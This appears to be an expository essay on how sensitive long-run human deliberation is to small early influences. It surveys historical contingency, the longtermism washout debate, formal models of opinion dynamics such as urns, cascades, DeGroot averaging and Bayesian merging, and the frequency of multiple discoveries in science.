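# How sensitive long-run human deliberation is to small early influences

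## What it means for an early influence to last or wash out

People deliberate when they revise their beliefs and values, alone or together, through evidence, argument and discussion. This happens over years in a person's life and over centuries in a society, and it has changed what most people think about slavery, the age of the Earth and who should vote. Historians, philosophers and social scientists disagree about how much the outcome depends on small early influences, such as which of two rival books came out first or which argument people happened to hear first.

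An early input is a small influence that enters deliberation before most of the evidence and argument. It washes out if its effect fades until the long-run result is the same as it would have been without it. A process is path dependent when its long-run result depends on the order of earlier steps or on chance events along the way. Convergence occurs when processes with different starting points, or separate groups, move towards the same result.

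Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. One way to judge whether its influence lasted is to ask how the biology of 1959 would have differed if the book had come out ten years earlier, or if Darwin had never written it. The historian Peter Bowler has considered the second possibility. According to *State of the field*, Kinzel's survey of the debate over whether science could have turned out otherwise, Bowler thinks that without the book biology would have had no theory of natural selection, and theories in which evolution advances towards a fixed goal would have dominated the late nineteenth century. That doesn't settle what biology would have been like in 1959, because biologists might have held the goal-directed theories for forty years and then dropped them.

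### Timing, route and destination

An early input can change when people reach a conclusion, how they reach it, or which conclusion they reach. If Darwin had never published, and this had only delayed the theory of natural selection until the 1920s, the timing alone would have changed. Biologists might also have reached the theory differently, through the statistics of plant breeding, with other examples and another name. The conclusion itself would have changed only if they had settled on some other theory and kept it.

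Route and destination are hard to pull apart when the route leaves marks. The philosopher of biology John Beatty has an example from evolution. Neither whales nor fish have legs, and the reason is the same for both: legs are no help to an animal that swims. But whales descend from four-legged animals and still carry rudimentary pelvises, as Beatty notes in *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006). Anyone who describes the two animals coarsely will call this convergence, and an anatomist will not. The same goes for beliefs. Two societies may both come to condemn slavery, one on religious grounds and the other on grounds of individual rights, and whether they have reached the same place depends on how finely one describes it. (The difference in grounds may start to matter once a new question comes up.)

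A difference in when populations reach an outcome can easily be mistaken for a difference in whether they ever will. The biologist Richard Lenski and his collaborators have kept twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli*, which began as clones of one another, evolving in identical conditions. Their growth medium contains citrate, which the bacteria could not use as food. After 30,000 generations none of the twelve had evolved the ability to use it, and by 31,500 generations one had. Beatty, in a later essay also titled *Replaying Life's Tape*, sets out two possible explanations. The successful population may have had a very rare mutation that the others would get in time, or its own history may have prepared it for a step that the others could not take. The team had frozen samples of every population every 500 generations, so they thawed ancestors of the successful line from before the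 change and let them evolve again many times. The ability reappeared repeatedly, which favours the second explanation. Strictly, though, the reruns show only that this line had a head start, and the other eleven may still evolve the ability.

Researchers cannot rerun a society's history from an earlier point. When a reform follows a famous book and the reformers credit the book, that is decent evidence of how the reform came about, but poor evidence that it would have failed without the book, since the reformers lived through only one version of events.

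The rediscovery of Gregor Mendel's work on heredity can lead to the opposite mistake, which is to conclude that its neglect only delayed biology by a generation. Mendel published in the 1860s to little notice, and in 1900 Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak announced similar findings. The historian Gregory Radick, as reported by Kinzel, doubts that delay was the only effect, for two reasons. The three men shared influences and had all known of Mendel's work at earlier stages of their research, so the early input was never really absent. Their findings also resembled Mendel's own conclusions "only in a piecemeal and distorted way".

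Even if a scientific verdict could have gone the other way at first, the alternative might not have lasted. The sociologist Harry Collins studied the early searches for gravitational radiation and concluded that physicists were reasonable to reject the first reports of large amounts of it, but could just as reasonably have accepted them. If Collins is right, a small push could have led physicists to accept the reports, but they might not have stood by that decision fifty years later, with better detectors. Kinzel distinguishes short-term contingency, where the initial decision could have been different, from long-term contingency, where the difference would have lasted. The philosopher Ian Hacking asks whether any successful investigation of the same subject would arrive at the same results, which is most naturally read as a question about the long term.

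However, a delay can change the final outcome if something irreversible happens in the meantime. If an early influence keeps people from reaching the better argument for ten years, and their country writes its constitution in the seventh, they may reach it too late to change the result.

### Unpredictability and causal dependence

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life like a tape and letting it run again, and expected a radically different result. Beatty noticed that Gould used this image to make two claims. The first is that the same starting point can lead to different outcomes, so nobody could have predicted the result, however much they knew about the start. Beatty calls this the unpredictability version of contingency. The second claim, causal dependence, is that a different starting point would have led to a different outcome.

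The outcome of a process can be unpredictable, dependent on where the process began, both, or neither. A marble released anywhere inside the rim of a bowl ends up at the bottom, so its resting place is predictable and doesn't depend on where it started. With two bowls side by side, the resting place depends entirely on where the marble is dropped, but anyone who sees the drop can predict it. When a ticket is drawn from a well-shuffled drum, nobody can foresee the number, and the order in which the tickets went in doesn't affect the odds. Gould thought that evolution was both unpredictable and dependent on its past. Beatty points out that historians often mean both when they call an event contingent, in the sense that what came before was necessary for it but did not guarantee it.

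Predictability alone does not show whether early influences affected the outcome of a deliberation. Even if no one could have told how a debate would end, a historian cannot conclude from this that any particular pamphlet decided it. Early influences can also matter when the outcome is predictable. An adult's religion is fairly easy to guess from the parents' religion because it depends so much on upbringing.

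When chance also affects the outcome, the sense of washing out that matters is that an early influence makes no difference to the odds of reaching a given conclusion. Suppose we could replay the past two centuries a hundred times with a certain book and a hundred times without it, and the public ended up accepting some conclusion in seventy runs of each set. The book would have made no difference to the odds, even though two runs, one picked from each set, may well end differently. A historian sees only one run, so can't compare the odds directly.

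### One push or a steady one

Some early influences happen once, such as a lecture or a pamphlet that goes out of print, while others recur. A book that schools assign every year influences each new class, and an AI adviser may raise one kind of consideration first in every conversation until its developer changes it. Even if the effects of single influences fade, a repeated one could keep a society's views permanently different from what they would otherwise have been.

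Other influences last because people with power keep them in place. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, treats this as one of the central cases of a society's values becoming fixed. The people in charge could change their minds and reshape society, but they don't. MacAskill also mentions the founders of the United States, who wrote their liberal values into a constitution. Those values have survived in recognisable form for some 250 years, probably not only because of the events of 1787 but also because many judges, teachers and officials have applied and taught the document since.

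If the effect of an early influence would fade once people stopped maintaining it, then it lasts mostly because of those people. But an early influence sometimes leads people to maintain it. MacAskill gives the example of someone who chooses to want to obey a favoured religious teacher and to keep having that wish. Anyone who acquires such a preference early has a reason to guard it against every later argument.

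### Why people ask

Much of the recent interest comes from longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh very heavily in decisions made now. Critics object that such effects wash out. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) states the objection more precisely as the claim that the expected difference in value between two actions shrinks so fast over time that near-term effects usually count for most. Greaves and MacAskill accept this claim for some decisions but deny it for the choices facing society as a whole. Critics who press the objection often make an exception for human extinction, which plainly would last. If these critics are right, there is good reason to work on survival but little reason to try to improve the values of people centuries from now. MacAskill replies that developments likely within present lifetimes could make other influences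 last too.

Greaves and MacAskill think it is false that an action's effects disappear over time, but find it more plausible that the foreseeable value of those effects does. An action may go on altering the world forever in ways that nobody could have predicted to be good or bad. Webb (2021), in *Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"*, models the claim about foreseeable value. A donor receives signals about what an intervention will achieve, and the signals get noisier the further ahead they reach. Even an effect that never ends can then have only finite expected value when the donor chooses, and that value may be lower than a short-lived alternative's. This result is about forecasting, not about washing out in the plain sense, where the early influence stops making a difference. Evidence for one kind of washing out does not establish the other.

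In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that nobody can be justified in believing that any action now available will have a non-negligible good influence a billion or more years from now. Part of his argument supposes that the chain of causes between an action and some distant benefit has an even chance of breaking in each century. The chance that it holds for a billion years is then less than one in 10 to the power of a million. But the even chance is an assumption, and the result is so small mainly because the period is so long. On the same assumption, the chain has a one in four chance of lasting two centuries and about a one in a thousand chance of lasting ten. To estimate whether an influence will last the next few hundred years, we need to know how often such chains really break and whether that rate is roughly constant.

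Others worry about the opposite, that whoever shapes early reflection shapes everything after it. MacAskill (2025) raises this worry about a future in which people can edit their own minds. Their final beliefs might then depend heavily on their starting beliefs, or on their first choices about how to change them. Advice from AI systems raises a similar worry in the nearer term. MacAskill and Davidson (2026) argue in *The importance of AI character* that it matters a great deal how honest, obedient or altruistic such systems are, and in another version of the essay, *AI character is a big deal*, they list good moral reflection among the things at stake. He, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas*, describe hidden influences that enter while developers are building AI systems and that social dynamics then amplify. They think early intervention may reverse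 the harm, which implies that the influences are not yet permanent but would not fade on their own.

### Evidence when history runs once

Stephen Jay Gould regretted that nobody can rerun the history of life. Researchers who want to know what an early input did have to use substitutes for a rerun.

Communities that developed apart are the closest natural equivalent to replaying history. Beatty describes how the biologist Jonathan Losos and colleagues studied *Anolis* lizards on Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico. No species lives on more than one of the islands, yet each island has a short-legged type that creeps along twigs, a longer-legged type that runs on trunks and on the ground, and two further types for other parts of the tree. Their body plans converged strikingly despite their separate histories. Human societies are harder to compare in this way, mainly because they have seldom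 been truly separate, so their agreement may come from a shared inheritance or from later contact. The philosopher Léna Soler adds, in Kinzel's account, that when two scientific traditions meet and try to reconcile their theories, they tend to transform them, and may therefore create the agreement that an observer thinks they discovered.

Experimenters can instead give parallel groups the same task and change one early input in some of them. This applies Lenski's method to people, and it is the only one of the four that gives real replays with human beings. But the groups usually last only hours or weeks and argue over things that matter little to them.

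In a simulation, a modeller can run the same century a thousand times with an early influence and a thousand times without it, then count how often each outcome occurs. But the result follows from the modeller's rules for how people persuade one another, and those rules are what is in dispute.

Finally, some studies trace the effect of a single cause, such as a book, a tool or a campaign, that reached some people or places before others for reasons unrelated to what they already believed. Those it reached later can serve as a comparison group. Such comparisons can measure an effect in real societies, but they usually stop after a few years or decades, and no comparison group remains once the cause has reached everyone.

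## Simple models in which small inputs fade or grow

When the rules for how people persuade one another are very simple, a reader can work out a simulation's result by hand. In the five models below, people inherit views, copy popular ones, follow strangers' choices, average their friends' opinions, or revise their beliefs by the laws of probability. Most deliberation contains a little of each, though no real society runs on any one of these rules. The models' results are hard to predict by intuition. For example, a rule that favours the leading side a thousand to one can still erase every early lead, and a source that people hardly listen to can eventually set everyone's opinion.

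### A chain that forgets

Suppose two towns are each divided between view A and view B. A persuasive preacher once passed through the first town, so 60% of its people hold A, compared with 50% in the second. In every generation, one in ten children of A-holders grow up to hold B, and one in ten children of B-holders grow up to hold A. After one generation, A's share in the first town is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 58%, while in the second it is still 50%. The gap shrinks by a fifth each generation, from 10 points to 8 after the first, about 1 after ten and about 0.1 after twenty.

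More generally, if the children of A-holders switch with probability a and the children of B-holders with probability b, each generation multiplies the gap by 1 − a − b. A's share approaches b/(a + b) from any starting point. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) derives both formulas for two competing languages. The preacher's influence fades because children of both groups have some chance of switching. If nobody switched, the gap would stay at 10 points.

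How fast the gap shrinks depends heavily on how often people switch. If only one child in a hundred does, the factor is 0.98, about 8 of the 10 points remain after ten generations, and the gap takes 34 generations to halve, which is most of a thousand years. It also matters whether the rate stays constant, as Schwitzgebel assumes for his chain of causes. If a view instead becomes harder to dislodge as it gets into laws and schoolbooks, the gap might shrink by 10% in the first generation, 5% in the second, 2.5% in the third, and so on. It would then shrink in every generation but never fall below about 81% of its original size.

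Griffiths and Kalish were mainly interested in a richer chain, which they call iterated learning. Each learner hears something from the previous learner, forms a view, and then says something to the next. The learner starts out finding some views more plausible than others, and these starting probabilities are called the prior. The learner updates them on what it hears using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on evidence, and then picks a view at random, with each view's chance of being picked equal to its updated probability.

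Suppose every learner starts out leaning 60–40 towards A and hears one remark from their teacher, which fits the teacher's view nine times in ten. A learner whose teacher held A will adopt A 85% of the time, and a learner whose teacher held B will do so 22% of the time. The first teacher's view therefore changes the first learner's chance of adopting A by 63 percentage points, the fifth learner's by 10 and the tenth's by 1. By the tenth learner, the chance of adopting A is close to 60% whichever view the first teacher held, which matches the learners' initial lean. Griffiths and Kalish proved that such chains return to the learners' shared prior whatever the languages are and however much each learner hears, as long as no view passes on perfectly. The first teacher's influence fades because it enters the chain only once, while the prior acts on every learner.

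The proof requires learners who all have the same prior and who adopt views in proportion to their credence. If they always pick the most likely view, the end point changes. In the example, every learner would believe the last remark and would mistake A for B as often as B for A, one time in ten, so the chain would settle at 50–50. With a prior of 95–5 in favor of A, nobody would ever adopt B.

People in a laboratory behave much as the theory predicts. Kalish and colleagues (2007), in *Iterated Learning*, had participants learn a relation between two quantities and passed each person's answers to the next person as examples. According to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), the chains settled on a rising straight line within one to four generations, whatever examples they started from. The review also reports that learners who do not follow Bayes' rule produce similar dynamics,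 since the essential conditions are imperfect learning and imperfect reproduction. However, participants had no reason to care about the relation and were not defending a position on it.

A chain can lose all trace of its starting point without ending at the truth. It ends at the learners' shared bias unless they also check what they hear against the world. The prior in this model covers everything that makes a view easy or hard to accept, including what people have learned about other subjects. An early input that altered one link in the chain would fade, but one that altered the prior of every later learner would change where the chain ends.

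### The urn and increasing returns

An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The mathematician George Pólya used this urn to model the spread of disease. It can also model opinion, with each ball representing an adherent of one of two schools. Each newcomer asks one adherent at random and joins that adherent's school.

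If the urn starts with r red balls and b blue, the expected share of red is r/(r + b) at every later time. Adding one red ball to the urn with one ball of each color raises the expected share from 1/2 to 2/3. The next draw moves the share to 3/4 with probability 2/3 or to 1/2 with probability 1/3, which still averages 2/3, so the extra ball's effect on the expected share never fades. In an urn of 100 red and 100 blue, the extra ball raises the expected share only from 0.5 to 101/201, or about 0.5025.

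Individual runs vary widely around these averages. In each run, the share fluctuates at first and then settles. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) explains that when the urn starts with one red and one blue ball, every final share between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Adding the extra red ball at that point raises the chance that red ends up with the majority from 50% to 75%. Adding it to the urn of 200 raises that chance only to about 53%. An early input matters more here because few others came before it.

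The sequence of colours from an urn that starts with one ball of each has exactly the same probabilities as a quite different process, which Franchini (2025) mentions in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*. In that process, red has a fixed appeal, drawn at random between 0 and 1 at the outset, and every newcomer independently chooses red with that probability. A historian who sees a single run settle at 70% red therefore can't tell whether early accidents put it there or whether red suited 70% of people all along. Only reruns would separate the two explanations, and experiments with parallel groups try to supply them.

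A small change to the rule of Pólya's urn also changes its long-run behaviour. Bernard Friedman studied an urn in which each draw adds balls of both colours, say 1,000 of the colour drawn and one of the other. In the infinite long run, the share of each colour always goes to one half, because the leading colour is drawn more often and so more of the single balls go to the colour that is behind. Pemantle remarks that many people find this counterintuitive. The expected distance from one half shrinks in proportion to the urn's size raised to the power −2/1,001, so halving it requires the urn to grow by a factor of more than 10 to the power of 150. An early influence that provably fades may therefore still outlast any society. If each draw instead adds nine balls of the colour drawn and one of the other, the distance halves when the urn grows 32-fold.

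Lasting leads appear when people favour the majority more than in proportion to its size. Franchini analyses a market in which each customer asks three randomly chosen earlier customers and follows the majority among them with probability p. Up to p = 5/6, early leads disappear and the market returns to an even split. Above that value, it settles on one of two uneven splits, and early events help to decide which. For example, the market ends at 50–50 when p = 0.8, but at 85–15 in favour of one product when p = 0.9. A modest change in how readily people conform can therefore determine whether early accidents affect the final split.

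In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist Brian Arthur describes why popular options might become more popular in this way. In his model, half the buyers naturally prefer technology A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each technology improves as more people use it, which Arthur calls increasing returns. At first all buyers choose their own favourite, so A's lead over B rises and falls at random. Once A is far enough ahead, even buyers who prefer B are better off with A, so everyone buys A from then on. If buyers who prefer B start choosing A when its lead reaches ten, one extra early buyer of A raises A's chance of winning from 50% to 55%. If they start at a lead of a hundred, the chance rises only to 50.5%.

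Arthur's result depends on how returns change as a technology spreads. If it gets worse or more expensive, as hydroelectric power does when the good dam sites run out, buyers turn to whichever option is behind, and early purchases have no lasting effect on market shares. If popularity doesn't affect returns, a lead typically grows only with the square root of the number of buyers, so after 10,000 purchases it is around 100 and the shares are practically equal. Both technologies can also survive if the improvements level off. If returns keep increasing, the process locks in, meaning that far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur 1989), the published version of the model, adds that expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in worse, and that ordinary taxes or subsidies cannot easily undo it.

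This model fits conventions well, such as the direction in which clock hands turn. Arthur mentions a 1433 clock in Florence cathedral whose hands turn anticlockwise, a design that disappeared after about 1550. The model fits beliefs less well. A large school of thought can offer a student more teachers, jobs and journals than a small one, and these are returns to joining it whether or not its doctrines are true. But a student may also notice that the doctrines are false, which has no equivalent in the urn or in Arthur's market.

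### Copying what others chose

In an information cascade, people have evidence about which option is better, but early accidents can still strongly affect the outcome. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) model people who face the same choice one after another. Suppose doctors are deciding whether to adopt a treatment that has a 50% chance of working. Each has private evidence that points the right way 70% of the time, and each can see what the earlier doctors chose but not why.

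The first doctor follows her own evidence. If the second doctor's evidence agrees with her choice, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel and he tosses a coin. When the first two have made the same choice, the third copies them even if her own evidence disagrees, because theirs probably outweighs it. The fourth doctor therefore learns nothing new from her choice, so he is in the same position and copies too, as does everyone after him. If the first two chose differently, their choices cancel and the third doctor is in the same position as the first.

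Suppose the treatment works. The first two doctors both adopt it with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 × ½ = 0.595, both reject it with probability 0.195, and split with probability 0.21. A split restarts the process, so the chance that the profession eventually adopts the treatment is 0.595/(0.595 + 0.195), or about 75%. The other 25% of cascades end in rejection, which is the wrong answer. In general, if each doctor's private evidence is right with probability p, the chance of a correct cascade is p(p + 1)/[2(1 − p + p²)]. A doctor who relied only on her own evidence would be right 70% of the time, so the observations of the entire profession add only about five percentage points.

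The profession ends up right 96% of the time if the first doctor's evidence happens to point the right way, but only 26% of the time if it points the wrong way. The order of the evidence also matters, since two favourable observations followed by two unfavourable ones lead everyone to adopt, while the reverse order leads everyone to reject. Even a slight difference in expertise can make things worse. If everybody knows that the first doctor is a little better informed than the rest, the second will follow her straight away, and the whole profession's choice will rest on her evidence alone. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, note that judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted in reverse order of seniority, which reduces this danger.

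Cascades are easy to overturn, however, because so little evidence supports them. After two adoptions, a careful observer should be 75% confident that the treatment works. A thousand more adoptions don't change that, because all those doctors were copying. A doctor with contrary private evidence is still 57% confident and adopts. But if someone publishes one unfavourable finding, no more reliable than a single doctor's evidence, a doctor whose own evidence is also unfavourable falls to 36% and rejects the treatment. Choices then depend on private evidence again, so other doctors can learn from them. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that when evidence is 75% accurate, 81% of cascades are correct if nobody publishes anything. This rises to 86% with an average of one public finding per thousand people, and to 98% with ten.

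They also discuss a New Mexico village where growers took up a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as the old seed. The share of growers using it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% in 1949 because the villagers decided it tasted worse. This reversal is consistent with a fragile consensus, but the growers may simply have tried the corn and disliked it.

This fragility depends on people knowing how little evidence the consensus rests on. Someone who mistakes a thousand imitators for a thousand independent witnesses will not abandon the consensus because of one published finding. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017) studies people who make roughly this mistake when they act in sequence, and finds that the earliest have undue influence on the eventual consensus. Fear of punishment and the practical advantages of doing what others do also make conformity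 harder to break as it spreads, whereas a pure cascade with a million followers is as easy to break as one with three.

Cascades also need choices too coarse to reveal the evidence behind them. If doctors could choose any dose, and adjusted it slightly in response to what they had seen, each would pass on some information and learning would continue. Learning also continues if they tell one another what they observed. In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that a group whose members can see one another's evidence eventually settles on the right choice. Deliberation lies somewhere between a cascade and such a group, because people give reasons, but most people accept most conclusions without hearing the reasons.

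### Averaging opinions and the common source

The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed an even simpler rule in 1974. People hold opinions on a numerical scale, and in each round everyone replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own and their contacts' opinions. The main consequence, described in *Granular DeGroot Dynamics* (2021), is that the opinions converge to the same value. That value is a weighted average of people's initial opinions, and each person's weight in it is their influence.

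A single early push does not fade in this model. If a pamphlet shifts one person's starting opinion by d points, it moves the final consensus by s × d, where s is that person's influence. In a town of 1,000 equally influential people, a push of 10 points to one of them moves the consensus by 0.01 points. Now suppose everyone gives half their weight to their own opinion and half to a local columnist's, while she gives half to her own and half to the town's average. Her starting opinion then makes up half of the consensus, so the same push to her moves it by 5 points, regardless of the town's size.

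Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, generalized this. In their model, each person starts with an independent, imperfect estimate of the truth. As the society grows, everyone's opinion converges to the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential person shrinks to zero. Small errors then cancel out, and no single early influence matters. They also found that how fast people reach consensus is unrelated to whether the consensus is right.

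Their result assumes that everyone starts with an opinion. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* considers networks where many people don't. Someone with no opinion adopts the view of the nearest informed person, and the final consensus may reflect only a fraction of the available evidence. If one informed person is nearest to 40% of the population, and everyone has the same number of contacts, that person's signal gets about 40% of the weight in the consensus. Reaching people before they have a view therefore gives far more influence than reaching them later.

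So far people start with evidence and never receive any more. Suppose instead that in every round the population moves a small part of the way towards new, independent evidence, and another small part towards a source that everybody consults, such as a standard textbook or an AI adviser. Write w for the weight on the source and e for the weight on the evidence:

new average = (1 − w − e) × old average + w × source + e × evidence

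The average stops moving when the pull of the source balances the pull of the evidence. That point lies w/(w + e) of the way from the evidence to the source. With w = 0.01 and e = 0.09, it is 10% of the way. If the evidence points to 0 on the scale and the source keeps recommending 100, the average settles at 10, regardless of where it started.

A source that speaks only once moves opinion by 1 point in that round, and each later round leaves 91% of the remaining shift. About 0.4 of a point remains after ten rounds, and less than a hundredth of a point after fifty. The steady source's effect lasts because it keeps replacing what the evidence removes, although it is no more persuasive in any given round.

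The outcome depends on the ratio of the two weights. Even a 1% weight on the source eventually moves opinion halfway to it if people also give only 1% to independent evidence. If they give the evidence no weight, opinion moves all the way to the source even when the source's weight is only 0.1%, although it then takes about 700 rounds to cover half the distance. Using many separate sources would reduce the problem because their errors partly cancel. For example, if a hundred advisers have independent errors of typically 10 points, their average is off by about 1 point. With a single common source, there is no such cancellation. But if the source itself learns from the evidence, its recommendation moves towards the right answer and the bias disappears.

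People who never change their minds act like a steady source of influence. In what physicists call the voter model, each person repeatedly copies the view of someone chosen at random. If everyone can be persuaded, the population eventually becomes unanimous. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) reviews a version with a few zealots, who influence others but never change their own views. In a well-mixed population with zealots on both sides, opinion keeps fluctuating and never reaches consensus. On average, each side's share of the persuadable people equals its share of the zealots. With one zealot against nine, the smaller side averages 10% of the persuadable people, as in the formula above. This average doesn't depend on how many persuadable people there are or what they first believed.

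The formula also assumes that the source is not influenced by its audience. If it is, the two may reinforce each other. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) models people and an AI system that learn from one another. When their mutual trust is slightly above a threshold, all 15 simulated runs end in a false belief.

### Learners who follow Bayes' rule

Under certain conditions, the starting beliefs of ideal reasoners matter less and less as evidence accumulates. Take two people who begin with 10% and 90% confidence in a theory and see the same 20 independent observations, each with a 70% chance of pointing the right way. The theory is true, and 14 observations favour it while 6 go against it. Each favourable observation multiplies a person's odds by 0.7/0.3, and each unfavourable one divides them by the same amount, so the odds grow by a factor of (7/3)⁸, or about 880. The sceptic is now 99.0%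 confident and the believer 99.99%, which reduces the gap between them from 80 percentage points to about 1.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a very general theorem of this kind in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962). If two people agree on which events have probability zero, and both update by Bayes' rule on the same growing stream of evidence, then with probability one their predictions about everything still to come grow arbitrarily close. The agreement about zero probabilities is essential, because someone who gives a theory no chance will still give it none after a million observations. The theorem covers only predictions of what people will observe. Two people can come to expect all the same observations and still disagree about questions that no observation bears on, which may include many moral questions.

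It also requires that both people know how the evidence relates to the question, or can at least learn this from the evidence. In the example, both assumed that observations are right 70% of the time. Suppose instead that they are only 90% sure of this, and think there is a 10% chance that the source is wrong 70% of the time. If 70% of an endless series of reports favour the theory, two explanations remain: the theory is true and the source is usually right, or the theory is false and the source is usually wrong. More reports from this source cannot distinguish between these explanations, so the believer's confidence settles at 98.8% and the sceptic's at exactly 50%.

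Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz showed in *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement Under Bayesian Learning* (2016) that much smaller doubts can be enough. Suppose Anna is 99% sure that a source is right 70% of the time, and Ben is 99% sure that it is right 65% of the time. Each spreads the remaining 1% evenly over every accuracy from 0 to 100%. Ten thousand reports come in, and 70% of them favour the theory. Anna expected that share if the theory is true, so she becomes practically certain of it. Ben expected 65% if it is true and 35% if it is false. The result fits neither, so he concludes that he misjudged the source. If the source could have had any accuracy, 70% favourable reports are as likely with a false theory as with a true one, so Ben goes back to whatever he believed at the start.

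Neither has made a mistake in reasoning, and beforehand each was nearly certain of learning the truth. If they had seen only twenty reports, Ben would have learned something, because 14 out of 20 is quite compatible with an accuracy of 65%. In this case more evidence makes the disagreement worse. The result depends on its assumptions, though. In the three economists' analysis, whether the disagreement stays large as the initial doubt shrinks depends on how much probability people give to sources behaving very differently from what they expect. Anna and Ben also have only one source. If they could test it on questions whose answers they already knew, they would soon agree about its accuracy, and then about the theory.

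### When an early input washes out

The first condition for an early input to wash out is that people can still leave the view it favoured, at a rate that does not fall too quickly. This condition fails under perfect copying and in a market where everyone has switched to the leading technology. It can also fail when a view becomes slightly harder to abandon with each generation, even if some people abandon it in every generation.

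For an early lead to fade, popularity must not attract new adherents too strongly. Conformity alone doesn't preserve the lead, which disappears in Franchini's market even when people follow the local majority four times in five. The lead shrinks when the trailing view's share of new adherents is larger than its current share of all adherents. In Pólya's urn the two shares are equal, and the effect of an early input then depends on how many inputs came before it.

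New evidence has to keep arriving from outside the discussion and reach other people. The doctors in a cascade have plenty of evidence, but others see only their choices. People also need to agree fairly closely on what the evidence means, or have some way to find out what it means, and nobody can have ruled out the right answer beforehand.

For its effect to fade, the input must also stop or respond to the evidence. If a source keeps pushing in the same direction, its effect approaches w/(w + e) of the distance to its own position, and this does not shrink over time unless the weights or the source's recommendations change. Whether an influence repeats can therefore matter more than how strong it is on any one occasion.

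Finally, the early influence has to fade before any irreversible step, such as adopting a constitution. In the chain with a factor of 0.8, about 5 of the 10 points remain after three generations.

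## Whether someone else would have made a missed discovery

The effect of an early input can also fade because somebody else would have supplied it later. If Charles Darwin had drowned on the voyage of the *Beagle*, biologists could still have learned of natural selection from Alfred Russel Wallace, who worked it out independently. When two or more people or teams independently make the same discovery, historians call it a multiple. If multiples are common, losing any one scientist mostly changes when people learn something, but if they are rare, abandoning one project can leave something undiscovered for generations.

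### Lists of multiples

The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of nearly 150 multiple discoveries in 1922. The usual examples include the calculus (Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz), the light bulb (Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan) and the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers at almost the same time. By 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had 261 examples. According to the blog (Roughly) Daily (2025), he also noticed that writers had been rediscovering the idea of multiple discovery since at least the early nineteenth century.

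Merton concluded that scientific discoveries are normally made by more than one person independently, and that those made by only one person are the ones that need explaining. He thought other researchers would have made many of these too if they had not read the published result and dropped their own projects.

The lists can't show whether multiples are usual, because Ogburn, Thomas and Merton looked for multiples and did not count the discoveries that only one person made. 261 multiples would be more than half of all discoveries if science had produced 500, but a tiny fraction if it had produced five million.

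Even a high share of multiples wouldn't show that discoveries are inevitable. The historian Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded men, each reaching for one apple at random. The number of men who reach for each apple then nearly follows the Poisson distribution. If the average is m, the chance that exactly k men reach for an apple is e⁻ᵐmᵏ/k!. With an average of one, about 368 apples are reached by no one, 368 by one man and 264 by two or more. So 42% of the apples reached are multiples, even though no one reaches more than a third of the apples on the tree.

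The psychologist Dean Simonton fitted the same distribution to lists of real multiples and got an average of about 0.8 discoverers per possible discovery. At that average, 35% of the discoveries that anyone makes are multiples, and people miss 45% of those within reach. The lists leave out missed discoveries and those made by only one person, so the estimate depends on the relative numbers of doubles, triples and larger multiples. In a Poisson distribution with average m, the ratio of triples to doubles is m/3, so 27 triples for every 100 doubles points to an average of 0.8. But list-makers are more likely to notice a discovery with three claimants than one with two, which pushes the estimate up. The model also assumes that every discovery is equally easy to reach.

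### Attempts at a rate

The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, brings together several studies that do have a denominator. In the spring of 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists whether anyone had ever beaten them to a result. Of those who answered, 63% said yes, and 16% said it had happened more than once. Those figures cover whole careers, which contain many projects. Only 1.2% said that someone had already anticipated their current project. Clancy assumes that they were halfway through on average, so he doubles the figure to roughly 2.5% per project. The two answers are compatible, because at 2.5% per project, a scientist who takes on about forty projects has a 63% chance of being beaten at least once.

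Structural biology comes closer to a complete count of competing projects. Researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit each finished model in the Protein Data Bank, which typically keeps it confidential until the paper appears. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein could therefore see when separate teams had been working on the same protein, or closely related ones, even if one team lost the race. Between 1999 and 2017 this happened for 2.9% of proteins.

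Painter and colleagues instead searched evolutionary medicine papers from 2007 to 2011 for technical words that were new to the field and that later papers adopted. Of 3,488 such words, 197 (5.6%) were introduced by more than one paper in the same year. Some of those papers may have shared an author, so Clancy thinks the true rate of independent introduction is plausibly 2–3% here as well.

Other methods give much lower figures. Michaël Bikard looked for pairs of papers that later authors often cite in the same parenthesis. He found 10,927 pairs in PubMed, a database of 29.3 million papers, or about one pair for every 2,700 papers. However, his method can only detect papers with at least five citations, and it needs the full text of at least three articles that cite both papers in a pair. If one paper in twenty met those conditions, the rate among those papers would be about 0.75%.

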